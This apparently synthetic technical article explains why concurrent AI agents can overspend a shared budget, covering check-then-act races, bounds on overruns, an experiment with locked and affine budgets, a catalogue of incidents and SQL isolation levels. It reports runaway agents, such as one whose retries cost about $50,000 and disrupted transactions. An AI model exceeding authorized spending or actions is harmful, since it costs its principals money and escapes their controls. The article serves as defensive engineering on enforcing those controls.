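# Enforcing spending and action limits on concurrent AI agents

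## Agents, budgets and the rules they must not break

Spending and action limits on AI agents are rules about what software may do for a person or an organization, such as how much money it may spend or which actions need permission first. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by placing an order or changing a database. Keeping one agent to a budget is fairly easy if it makes one purchase at a time. It is harder when several agents draw on the same money and run concurrently, meaning that their work overlaps in time, because each purchase can fit under the limit while the total exceeds it. Database engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

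### How agents act, and why they run in parallel

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent, Claude Code, defines a tool as any action the model can take, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a request and answers with one or more tool calls, a program around the model runs them and returns the results, and the model uses the results to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports.

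The program around the model, called the harness, starts other agents, handles errors, and can block a tool call before it runs. The model can only request a payment. Other software acts on the request, so a developer can put a check between the request and the payment. Writing "respect the budget" into the prompt is weaker because, as Peng (2026) argues in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, it puts no enforceable barrier in front of the payment.

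A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context window (the text the model can take into account at one time), tools and permissions, and it reports only to its parent. Two subagents of the same parent therefore do not see each other's work unless they share it some other way, such as through a file.

The main reason to run agents in parallel is to save time. A model takes seconds or minutes to produce its next step, while a tool call typically takes milliseconds, so running several agents at once can save much of the wait. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, cites MegaAgent, a system that took 800 seconds with parallel groups of agents and 4,505 seconds without them. But because a model takes so long to produce each step, a figure that an agent read beforehand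 may be out of date by the time it acts.

Parallel work also costs more. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, estimates that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. The gain depends on whether the task can be split into separate parts. The slides describe an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler of roughly 100,000 lines in two weeks, for less than $20,000. At one stage all sixteen ran into the same bug, and the extra agents didn't help until the developers changed the harness so that different agents saw different failures. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use teams of agents where one agent would do better.

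Even so, some teams are now very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a small virtual machine without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a pipe to a gateway, a trusted component that every protected tool call must pass through. The gateway called the Claude model and forwarded the agents' requests to a shared code repository and to a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. Martin says the database was chosen partly because it could handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Earlier, the researchers had tried putting a whole team on one machine, but more than half of the runs with 100 agents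 had to be stopped or restarted because the shared memory, disk or processor capacity ran out.

Unlike those agents, personal agents have things to buy. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Constantin (2026) describes a purchase in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card, and the approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

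OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within parameters "such as spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Visa and OpenAI had described similar controls in June. Possible uses include coding agents that buy computing power or access to other services for themselves (Axios, 2026, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*). A person who approves each purchase can keep the running total, but software has to keep it once agents buy without that approval.

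### Effects, commit points and invariants

An effect is a lasting change that an agent makes outside itself, such as a payment, a message or a database write. Reading a price or reasoning about whether to pay it is not an effect. Harnesses already use this distinction. If a model requests several tools in one turn, Anthropic's agent software can run the read-only ones at the same time, but it runs those that change something one after another to avoid conflicts. This ordering covers only the calls within that turn, not those of a second agent in its own session.

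The commit point is the moment after which nobody can withhold the effect. For a card payment, this is roughly when the payment service accepts the charge, and for an email, when the mail server sends it on. A later refund or apology is a new effect with its own commit point. A check that runs after the commit point can detect a violation but cannot prevent it.

An invariant is a statement about the system that must hold at every moment, such as "total spending never exceeds $100". If spending reaches $130 at noon and refunds bring it down to $90 by evening, the system has still broken the invariant, even though the month's accounts may look fine.

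To keep an invariant while several agents are working, software needs some atomic operations, which no other process can interrupt or see half done. In an example from UT Austin's slides, an agent's script tries to create a folder named after a task in a shared location before starting on that task. The operating system lets only one such attempt succeed, so if two scripts try at the same instant, one creates the folder and takes the task, while the other gets an error and picks different work.

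The folder serves as a lock, a marker that only one process can hold at a time. Other processes must wait or go elsewhere until the holder releases it. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database applies entirely or not at all. In a transfer between two bank accounts, for example, the database must never take $20 from one account without adding it to the other, even if the power fails halfway.

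### Kinds of limit

People put many different rules on agents, and the rules differ in what software has to know in order to check them.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the check has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one call | No single purchase above $50 | The amount in the request |
| Cap on total spending | All agents together spend at most $100 | The amount, plus everything already spent |
| Count or rate quota | At most 60 searches a minute | Recent calls by every agent under the quota, and the clock |
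| Exactly once | Pay this invoice one time | Whether an earlier attempt went through |
| Act only while permission is live | Send the report only while the manager's approval stands | The present state of the approval |
| Rule spanning two services | Hold a hotel booking only together with the matching flight | Records at both companies |

Checking a cap on a single call requires only the cap and the request. If no purchase may exceed $50, a $20 purchase is within the cap whatever other agents are doing. Peng calls this kind of rule stateless, and calls a rule stateful if it also depends on changing records. In the paper's example, the stateless rule denies any transfer above 10 credits. The stateful rule adds the transfer to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and denies it if the total exceeds the team's limit. The two rules differ by about a line of code, but the stateful one needs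 a figure that another agent may be changing at the same moment. Peng finds the same dependence in refunds, seat reservations, cloud quotas and checks against duplicate payments.

It is hard to ensure that an agent makes a payment exactly once when a reply can go missing. If the connection drops after the agent sends a payment, it cannot tell whether the money moved. Trying again may pay the bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats such retries as part of the wider problem of keeping authorization valid while work overlaps and effects arrive late. It defines a permission as a specific operation that a policy allows, and an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer. Either may end before the agent has finished. In the paper's example, an assistant prepares a report and queues it for delivery. If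 someone withdraws the approval while the message waits, the message may no longer be valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) requires the justification to be current, for that exact effect, at the moment of commit.

A rule that covers two services is awkward to enforce because each service commits its changes separately. An airline and a hotel, for example, keep separate databases, so one booking can exist for a time while the other does not.

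Companies may combine several of these kinds in one product. OpenAI expects to offer controls that include purchase categories, which software can check for each order separately, and time periods, after which a permission expires. It also expects to offer a "spending limit", but its statement doesn't make clear whether this would cap each purchase or the total. The difference matters much more when two purchases can happen at the same time.

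### Hard limits, alerts and late stops

A hard limit is one that the system must never cross. To enforce it, software has to refuse any effect that would cross the limit before that effect's commit point. An alert only notifies somebody that spending has reached a certain level, and spending can continue. A stop after crossing halts further work once the total has reached the cap, but it doesn't prevent or undo the spending that took the total there or past it. In OpenAI's help page for administrators, *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, usage alerts are set separately from the monthly usage limits for each person and the spending cap for the whole workspace, so an administrator who sets only an alert has not capped spending.

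Anthropic's agent software has an optional dollar budget for each run, and spending by subagents counts toward it. Once spending reaches the budget, the software starts no more subagents and stops any still running in the background. As described, this limit depends on money already spent, so a run could go over budget. With a $10 budget and $9.90 already spent, a 30-cent model call would bring the total to $10.20 if the software allowed the call because spending was still below the limit.

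A 20-cent overrun on a model call is unlikely to bother anyone, and the call's exact price is hard to know in advance because it depends on how much the model writes. An ordinary purchase has a known price, so software can compare it with the remaining budget before paying. A company may also have a contractual reason not to go even a cent over, so stopping an agent after it overspends is a poor substitute for checking first.

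### Three purchases and one budget

Take a lead agent with $100 to spend on setting up a small website. Purchases so far come to $70. Three subagents, A, B and C, are working in parallel, and each has reached the point of buying something for $20: A a font license, B a set of photographs, C a domain name. The sellers are three unrelated companies. The rule is a hard cap on total spending, so a purchase may go ahead only if

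amount already spent + price ≤ $100.

Any one of the purchases alone would bring the total to $70 + $20 = $90, which is within the $100 cap. All three would bring it to $70 + (3 × $20) = $130, which is $30 over. Even two would bring it to $110, so only one can go through. A separate cap of $20 on each purchase would allow all three, and none of the sellers has grounds to refuse, since each receives a single ordinary order for $20.

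## How parallel agents overspend a shared budget

Suppose the three subagents keep their running total in a shared database, and the developer has written a check that runs before each payment:

```
spent = read_total()
if spent + price <= 100:
    pay(seller, price)
    add_to_total(price)
else:
    refuse()
```

For one agent that buys one thing at a time, this code is correct. With $70 spent, a $20 purchase brings the total to $90, and the code refuses the next one because 90 + 20 is more than 100. But three agents run three copies of the code, and nothing keeps the copies from overlapping. They might run in this order:

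| Time (seconds) | Event | Total in the database | Money actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A reads $70 and passes the check | $70 | $70 |
| 0.1 | B reads $70 and passes the check | $70 | $70 |
| 0.2 | C reads $70 and passes the check | $70 | $70 |
| 1.0 | The font company charges A's $20 | $70 | $90 |
| 1.1 | The photo library charges B's $20 | $70 | $110 |
| 1.2 | The domain seller charges C's $20 | $70 | $130 |
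| 1.3 | A adds $20 to the total | $90 | $130 |
| 1.4 | B adds $20 to the total | $110 | $130 |
| 1.5 | C adds $20 to the total | $130 | $130 |

Spending passes the cap at 1.1 seconds, when the photo library accepts its charge. The database still shows $70 then and doesn't show a total above $100 until 1.4 seconds. All three agents followed the rule as written, but they applied it to a figure that left out purchases already in progress. This is a check-then-act race, in which a program checks a condition, another process changes it, and the first program acts on the outdated result.

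If A had finished before B read the total, B would have found $90 there and refused. The same code can therefore pass a test one day and overspend the next, depending on timing. This can happen even when the agents share a processor. Python's asyncio library runs many tasks in one thread and switches between them whenever a task has to wait for a reply. In the code above, the wait for the seller falls between the check and the addition, so other tasks can check the old total before the purchase is added.

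Moving `add_to_total` above `pay` would shorten the gap without closing it, because two agents could still both read $70 before either added its $20.

### How far over the cap spending can go

Let B be the cap, c the most any one call can cost, and n the largest number of calls in flight at once. A call is in flight from when the software allows it until its cost appears in the recorded total. The agents have therefore spent at most the recorded total plus the cost of the calls in flight.

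Some budget code checks only that some money is left, meaning that spent < B. Take the last call that this code allows. The recorded total at that moment is below B, and at most n calls are in flight, including the new one. Together they can add at most nc, so

final spending < B + nc.

With a $100 cap and three $20 purchases in progress at once, total spending cannot exceed $160. If the database shows $99 spent, all three purchases pass the check and spending ends at $159.

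The code at the start of this section is stricter, since it requires that spent + c ≤ B. When it allows its last call, the recorded total is at most B − c, and so

final spending ≤ (B − c) + nc = B + (n − 1)c.

That gives $140 in the example. Spending can reach that amount if the database shows $80 when all three agents check it. Each agent finds that 80 + 20 ≤ 100, and together they spend another $60. In the timeline, spending stopped at $130 only because it started from $70.

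A single agent that makes one call at a time (n = 1) never exceeds B under the stricter check. With the check for spent < B, it can exceed B by almost the price of one call. A check that runs only after each call, like the late stops described earlier, allows the same kind of overrun, even without a race.

If n agents each make a purchase of c dollars, the possible excess is (n − 1)c, regardless of the size of the cap. A thousand agents making one $20 purchase each could bring spending on a $100 budget to $20,080, an excess of $19,980, and could exceed a $1 million budget by the same amount.

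Both bounds assume that every cost is added to the recorded total and never overwritten, so `add_to_total` must be atomic. If each agent instead writes back the figure it read earlier plus $20, all three write $90, and the database shows $90 when $130 has been spent. A further $10 purchase would pass the check, and every later check would also use a total that is $40 too low. If this happens repeatedly, the overrun can keep growing.

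Delays in recording costs make n larger. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A check that reads the billing data therefore misses the last day of calls.

### An experiment with three agents

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with real model calls and compared it with four safer designs. Khan, an independent researcher, also wrote the software library behind two of those designs, so the comparison is partly a test of Khan's own solution. In each trial, three child agents sharing one budget started at the same time, and each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5.

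The paper's unit of money, the "micro-cent", is misleadingly named. It equals $0.00001, which is a thousandth of a cent rather than a millionth. The usual cap was 60 units, or $0.0006. A call cost 23 units, but the software estimated 31 beforehand as a precaution.

| Version | Cap (units) | Calls allowed per trial | Mean spending (units) | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
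| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, higher cap (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three children passed the check before any of them had recorded a cost, and they spent 3 × 23 = 69 units. This is the same failure as in the website example.

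The locked versions work roughly like this:

```
with lock:
    if spent + estimate > cap:
        refuse()
    spent = spent + estimate
cost = call_model()
with lock:
    spent = spent - estimate + cost
```

Only one child can hold the lock at a time, so the check and the addition become a single atomic step. The amount added before the call is a reservation, money set aside so no other agent can spend it. Each child releases the lock after updating the total and before calling the model, so the slow calls can still overlap. In the website example, agent A would raise the total from $70 to $90 before B could read it. The check would then reject B and C, and spending would end at $90.

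Khan's locked counter allowed only one call because two reservations of 31 units come to 62, just over the cap, although two calls would actually have used only 46. Once the first call finished and its actual cost replaced the estimate, 37 units were free, enough for another reservation. But the code had already rejected the other two children instead of making them wait.

Splitting the budget avoids the shared counter by giving each child its own share at the start, which is all it can spend. With a cap of 60, each share was 20 units, less than the estimate for one call, so every child's call was refused. With a cap of 100, the shares were large enough and all three calls went ahead. Splitting the website budget's remaining $30 three ways would cause the same problem as the cap of 60, because each agent would get $10 and none could make a $20 purchase, although there is enough money for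 one.

In Khan's library, a budget is a value of an affine type, which means the program can use it at most once and the compiler forbids copying it. The programming language Rust supports this directly. After one part of a Rust program passes such a value to another, the compiler rejects any later attempt by the first part to use it. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and produces a new one holding the remainder. Splitting a budget uses up the original and produces two smaller budgets.

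Khan wrote three Rust translations of the faulty pattern. One gave the same budget to two children, another copied the budget, and the third kept using the parent budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A locked counter is just as safe if the programmer remembers the lock, but with the affine type, the compiler catches the mistake before the program can overspend.

A stricter kind of type, called linear, requires the program to use each value exactly once. Khan preferred the affine kind because an agent may finish its task, or fail, with money left over, and throwing away an unspent budget can't break a cap.

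The program, not the compiler, checks the cap by ordinary subtraction as it runs, and this check depends on estimates that are high enough. Code with permission to create budgets can create an extra one, and the protection covers only a single running process. The approach is of little direct use to most of the developers in Khan's survey, because Python has no affine types and Khan estimates that Python frameworks account for seven or eight of every ten incidents collected.

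Of the four zeros in the table, only those for the locked Python counter and the split budget with a cap of 60 come from the test that the unlocked counter failed, and the split budget passed by refusing every call. The split budget with a cap of 100 was in no danger of overspending, since even the unlocked code would have spent only 69. The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 unit per call, so three calls could not have come near 60, though the result does show that the lock let only one child through.

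The 30 trials are closer to one trial repeated 30 times than to 30 independent ones. Khan ran the model at temperature zero, which makes it give nearly the same output every time, and Python switched between the tasks in a predictable order. Khan sensibly doesn't rely on a standard significance test, which assumes independent trials. Such a test would give a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a gap at least as large as 30 of 30 versus 0 of 30 if the versions were equally likely to overspend.

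I'd trust the experiment as a demonstration of the mechanism.

It doesn't show how often the race would occur in a working system, where agents start and finish at irregular times. Khan also tried the unlocked counter with several caps, and it overspent exactly when three calls together cost more than the cap. A developer who tests such code with a generous budget would not see the overspending.

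### Overspending with a single agent

Khan's other main comparison uses a single agent, so it involves no race. The agent keeps retrying a failed step, a scenario modelled on a real failure in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The cap was 540 units, or $0.0054, and each combination of software and model ran ten times.

The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen ran with step limits. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards calls to models, kept a running total in dollars, as did a small LangGraph add-on that Khan wrote in the style of a tool called AgentGuard. The table gives mean spending as a percentage of the cap.

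| Software | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, step limit | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, step limit | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, step limit | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with cost add-on | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's Rust library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

A step limit doesn't control how much each step costs. AutoGen, limited to four turns, spent a third of the budget with one model and nine times the budget with another. These limits were never meant as spending caps, but Khan included them because some developers use them that way.

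LiteLLM and the add-on did much better, but both added up the cost only after each call returned, so they allowed one call too many, which matches the bound for n = 1. Khan tested LiteLLM version 1.78.6 or later, and newer releases may behave differently.

The Rust library never overspent, although its 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 means that it refused the first call. In a second round, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of 2,000 units ($0.02), the five other systems overspent in all 30 runs and the library in none. Those runs were again nearly identical. The library also never overspent in 160 runs at four temperatures, which are better evidence because they varied more.

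These single-agent results came from checking a high enough estimate against the cap before each call, not from the affine type. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates stayed under the cap in 30 of 30 runs. When Khan simulated the library in Python with a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the cap on Claude and 153% on Llama.

### Overruns in practice

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Khan collected reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults. The search covered 21 projects for building or running agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a discussion whose title reported runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' discussions for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. To be included, a report had to state a loss or a jump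 in token use, describe a specific fault, or show that the project's maintainers had acknowledged the problem.

Of the 110 entries, Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents. Another 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150.

A second person then labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. But the labels were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request, which don't correspond exactly to Khan's division into 63, 28, 14 and 5, so the high agreement doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63.

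Khan also sorted all 110 entries, not just the confirmed incidents, by what drove up the cost:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or misleading cost information | 22 | 9 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the model provider | 6 | 3 |
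| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

The race conditions belong under delegation. By these counts, retry loops are more than twice as common as checks defeated by concurrency, though Khan at one point calls such checks the most common failure in the catalogue.

Even the count of 11 is uncertain. When a second rater assigned the mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44, and Khan says retry loops and delegation are especially hard to tell apart. Some entries fit two mechanisms. In one, the software ignored a developer's setting to turn off retries, so the entry is both a retry loop and a dropped setting. The paper also contradicts itself by stating elsewhere that nobody had independently checked the mechanisms. The table is safer to read as a list of mechanisms that occur than as a ranking.

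The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them in projects likely to have them and the catalogue has no count of the agents that ran without trouble. It does show that similar failures recurred in many separately developed projects. Khan partly checked this with 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget keywords, and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person coded those reports, and the result measures the share of projects with relevant reports, not the share of agents or runs affected.

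As far as the published details show, the best-known recent overrun came from one agent repeatedly attempting the same correction, rather than from a race between agents. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the case in an article on *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the details. A financial company had set an agent to sort out discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

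Churchill blames the lack of a ceiling that would stop the agent before its next paid call. The bounds above support that diagnosis. The calls cost roughly $3.30 each on average, so if the company had set a $1,000 cap and ten such calls had passed the check at the same time, they would have overspent by about $30. Spending could reach $50,000 only if the cap were missing or the record of spending were badly wrong.

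A prepaid balance does not cap spending if it refills automatically. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive who paid for his coding sessions from a prepaid wallet that charged his card another $1,000 every time it ran out. A concurrency lock on that balance would have kept the arithmetic correct but would not have stopped the spending.

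## Isolation levels and the anomalies each one allows

The locked counter in Khan's experiment works only inside one running program. When subagents run as separate programs, the total is usually kept in a database. Putting the check and the addition into one transaction prevents overspending only at some isolation levels. The isolation level determines which kinds of interference between concurrent transactions the database prevents. At the default level of the PostgreSQL database, three agents using transactions can still spend $130 against a $100 budget.

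### Four levels and four anomalies

Serializable, the strongest level, guarantees that concurrent transactions have the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order. If the three website purchases are serializable, one of them comes first, and the other two fail the limit check because $90 is already spent. The programmer only has to make sure each transaction is correct when it runs alone.

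Weaker isolation levels reduce waiting and failed transactions, but they allow anomalies, which are results that could not occur if the transactions ran one at a time, whatever the order. In a dirty read, one transaction reads a change that another has not yet committed (made permanent). Suppose agent A's purchase raises the total from $70 to $90, and agent B reads $90 and refuses to buy. If A's transaction then fails and rolls back (undoes its changes), the total returns to $70, and B has refused because of a purchase that never happened.

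In a lost update, two transactions read the same value and the later write overwrites the earlier one, as when several agents all write back $90. A phantom is a row that appears while a transaction is running. If transaction A adds up a table of purchases and transaction B then inserts another purchase, A's sum is out of date, although no row that A read has changed.

Write skew occurs when two transactions read the same data and then change different parts of it. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) gives the example of a rule that at least one doctor must be on call. Alice and Bob are on call. Two transactions each count two doctors, then one takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off. Either transaction alone would have satisfied the rule, and neither overwrites the other's change, but together they leave nobody on call.

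The 1992 SQL standard defined each isolation level by which of three anomalies it had to exclude. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein et al., 1995) showed that these definitions were ambiguous and that a database could exclude all three anomalies without being serializable. It also described snapshot isolation, a level missing from the standard.

Read committed excludes dirty reads but lets the data change between statements. Repeatable read, as Berenson and colleagues interpreted the standard, keeps every row a transaction reads locked until the transaction ends, but new rows can still appear. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the data that was committed when it began. It can commit only if no other transaction has since committed a change to the same data it changed, a rule called first-committer-wins.

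| Isolation level | Dirty read | Lost update | Phantom | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read committed | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read (with locks) | Excluded | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Snapshot isolation | Excluded | Excluded | Sometimes possible | Possible |
| Serializable | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

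Snapshot isolation sometimes allows phantoms. A query repeated within a transaction returns the same rows each time, so phantoms in the narrow sense don't occur. But a transaction can still act on a set of rows while another is adding to that set. "A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels" (1995) gives the example of a list of tasks that may take at most 8 hours in total. Two concurrent transactions each find 7 hours and each add a one-hour task, which brings the total to 9. Concurrent agents can overspend a shared budget in the same way. The paper classes this case as a phantom and reserves "write skew" for changes to existing data, but both are now commonly called write skew.

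### One budget in SQL, three ways

Take PostgreSQL, with $70 spent and agents A, B and C starting at the same moment. Each agent pays its seller only after its transaction commits. The first version of the code keeps the total in a single row:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT spent FROM budget WHERE id = 1;   -- returns 70
-- the program checks that 70 + 20 <= 100
UPDATE budget SET spent = 90 WHERE id = 1;
COMMIT;
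```

At read committed, all three agents read 70 and pass the check. A's update locks the row, so B and C wait until A commits, then write 90 over A's 90. All three transactions succeed, and the database shows $90 when the agents have spent $130.

Snapshot isolation prevents this. When B tries to change a row that A has changed since B's snapshot, PostgreSQL cancels B's transaction with an error. The program has to retry the transaction, and this time it reads 90 and refuses.

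The second version stores no total. It gives every purchase its own row and adds them up:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT SUM(price) FROM purchases;        -- returns 70
-- the program checks that 70 + 20 <= 100
INSERT INTO purchases (agent, price) VALUES ('A', 20);
COMMIT;
```

Snapshot isolation doesn't help here. Each agent finds $70 in its snapshot and inserts a new row, and because no two agents change the same row, all three transactions commit. The table correctly adds up to $130, which exceeds the cap.

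One remedy, which Ports and Grittner describe, is to add a dummy row that every transaction has to update, so that the transactions conflict and first-committer-wins applies. This matters most where snapshot isolation is the only level available, as in the Amazon database that *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes. Its developers give customers table designs that force such conflicts, as well as the command SELECT ... FOR UPDATE, which locks the rows it reads.

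In PostgreSQL, locking the existing purchases would not enforce the cap, because the row that breaks it doesn't exist yet. Under snapshot isolation, locking a shared dummy row is also not enough unless the agents update that row. If they only lock it, agent B waits for agent A to finish and then continues with its old snapshot, which doesn't include A's purchase.

The third version goes back to a single row and puts the check inside the update:

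```sql
UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 20
WHERE id = 1 AND spent + 20 <= 100;
```

The database returns the number of rows the statement changed. The agent may pay if that number is one and must refuse if it is zero.

This conditional update is safe even at read committed. According to *Transaction Isolation*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, an update waits if another transaction is changing its row. Once that transaction commits, PostgreSQL evaluates the WHERE condition again on the new version of the row. B's statement first found 70, but after A commits, it tests whether 90 + 20 ≤ 100, which is false, so it changes nothing. If A's transaction fails, B's update proceeds from 70. In both cases, the check and the addition use the same version of the row, and no other agent can change the row between them.

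The conditional update works more because the transactions share a row than because it is a single statement. A developer could write a single INSERT whose condition sums the purchases table, but at read committed, three concurrent copies could still each find $70 and add a row, because they have no common row to wait on. The conditional update protects the budget only if every program that spends from it uses the same condition and checks the number of rows changed before paying.

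The results for all three versions, assuming that programs retry after an error, are:

| Version | Read committed | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the total, write it back | $130 spent, $90 recorded | $90 spent | $90 spent |
| Sum the purchases, insert a row | $130 spent | $130 spent | $90 spent |
| Conditional update | $90 spent | $90 spent | $90 spent |

### How PostgreSQL detects write skew

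The traditional way to make transactions serializable is to lock everything they read or write until they finish. PostgreSQL's developers thought this too slow, and until version 9.1 a user who asked for the serializable level got snapshot isolation instead. Version 9.1 introduced serializable snapshot isolation, which still runs transactions on snapshots but aborts a transaction when it detects a particular pattern.

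The theory behind it comes from Adya's 1999 thesis, *Weak Consistency*, which defines isolation levels precisely. Adya, Liskov and O'Neil briefly summarize that work in *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard*, where they object that the 1995 definitions were too closely tied to locking and ruled out other methods that give correct results. Their definitions use a graph in which each committed transaction is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first must come earlier in any one-at-a-time order. If the arrows form a loop, no such order exists. The weakest level forbids only loops made entirely of writes, while serializability forbids every loop.

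In the second SQL version, A's sum leaves out the row that B inserts, so A must come before B. But B's sum also leaves out A's row, so B must come before A, which closes the loop. Both arrows are read-write conflicts, meaning that one transaction read data as it was before a concurrent transaction changed it. Ports and Grittner rely on a theorem by Fekete and colleagues, which states that every loop under snapshot isolation contains two read-write conflicts in a row,

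T1 → T2 → T3,

and that T3 is the first transaction in the loop to commit. T1 and T3 can be the same transaction. In the budget example, the sequence is A → B → A.

PostgreSQL therefore looks for two consecutive conflicts instead of whole loops. It records the data each transaction has read, including the search conditions, so it can detect when another transaction inserts a row that would have matched. These records don't make any transaction wait. If A commits first, PostgreSQL rolls back B and C, and when they retry, each reads $90 and refuses.

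The shortcut sometimes aborts a harmless transaction. If the only arrows are C → B → A, the order C, B, A is valid, but PostgreSQL may still abort one of the three. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, the serializable level reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation. A shared budget is probably a harder case, because all overlapping purchases conflict with each other.

A transaction can abort as late as its commit, so the PostgreSQL manual warns programs not to rely on anything a transaction has read until it commits. An agent therefore shouldn't pay from inside the transaction, because a rollback would remove the purchase from the table without reversing the card charge.

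### Defaults in PostgreSQL and MySQL

| Database | Default level | What "repeatable read" means | How "serializable" works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Read committed | Snapshot isolation | Snapshots, plus a check for dangerous conflicts |
| MySQL (InnoDB) | Repeatable read | Plain reads use a snapshot, writes use the latest data | Plain reads inside a transaction also take locks |

MySQL's default level, repeatable read, is nominally stricter than PostgreSQL's default but still allows lost updates. According to MySQL's *Transaction Isolation Levels*, a plain SELECT at this level reads from a snapshot, while an UPDATE works on the newest data. In the first SQL version, B would read 70 from its snapshot, wait for A, and write 90 over A's 90, just as at read committed. The manual advises against mixing the two kinds of statement in one transaction at repeatable read. The conditional update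 avoids the problem because it checks and changes the newest data.

*Lost Update WITH CONSISTENT SNAPSHOT* (Xu, 2025) reported such a lost update in MySQL 9.2 as a critical bug. MySQL closed the report as "Not a Bug". One of its developers replied that reads and writes use different views of the data, and that MySQL makes "no promise or effort" to check that the two agree.

MariaDB, an offshoot of MySQL, has since added an option that makes repeatable read prevent lost updates, according to *MariaDB Snapshot Isolation* (2024) by Jepsen, which tests whether databases behave as their makers claim. Jepsen had not yet tested the option. *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Jepsen's report on the version that runs on several machines, describes lost updates even when nothing had failed, at a level that MariaDB places "between Serializable and Repeatable Read". The name of a level is a poor guide to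 its behavior, so a developer choosing one for a budget should test the actual product with two overlapping purchases.

### Checks outside the transaction

A strong isolation level does not help if the check and the write are in different transactions. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, found that this fault was more common in online shops than weak isolation. They examined 12 popular self-hosted shop programs, written in four languages. About two million websites used these programs, more than half of all online shops at the time.

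Their tool recorded the database commands that each program sent during ordinary use, such as filling a cart and checking out. It then used an extension of Adya's graphs to find which requests could interfere if they overlapped. The researchers tried these combinations on their own test shops and confirmed that the successful attacks failed when the requests ran one at a time.

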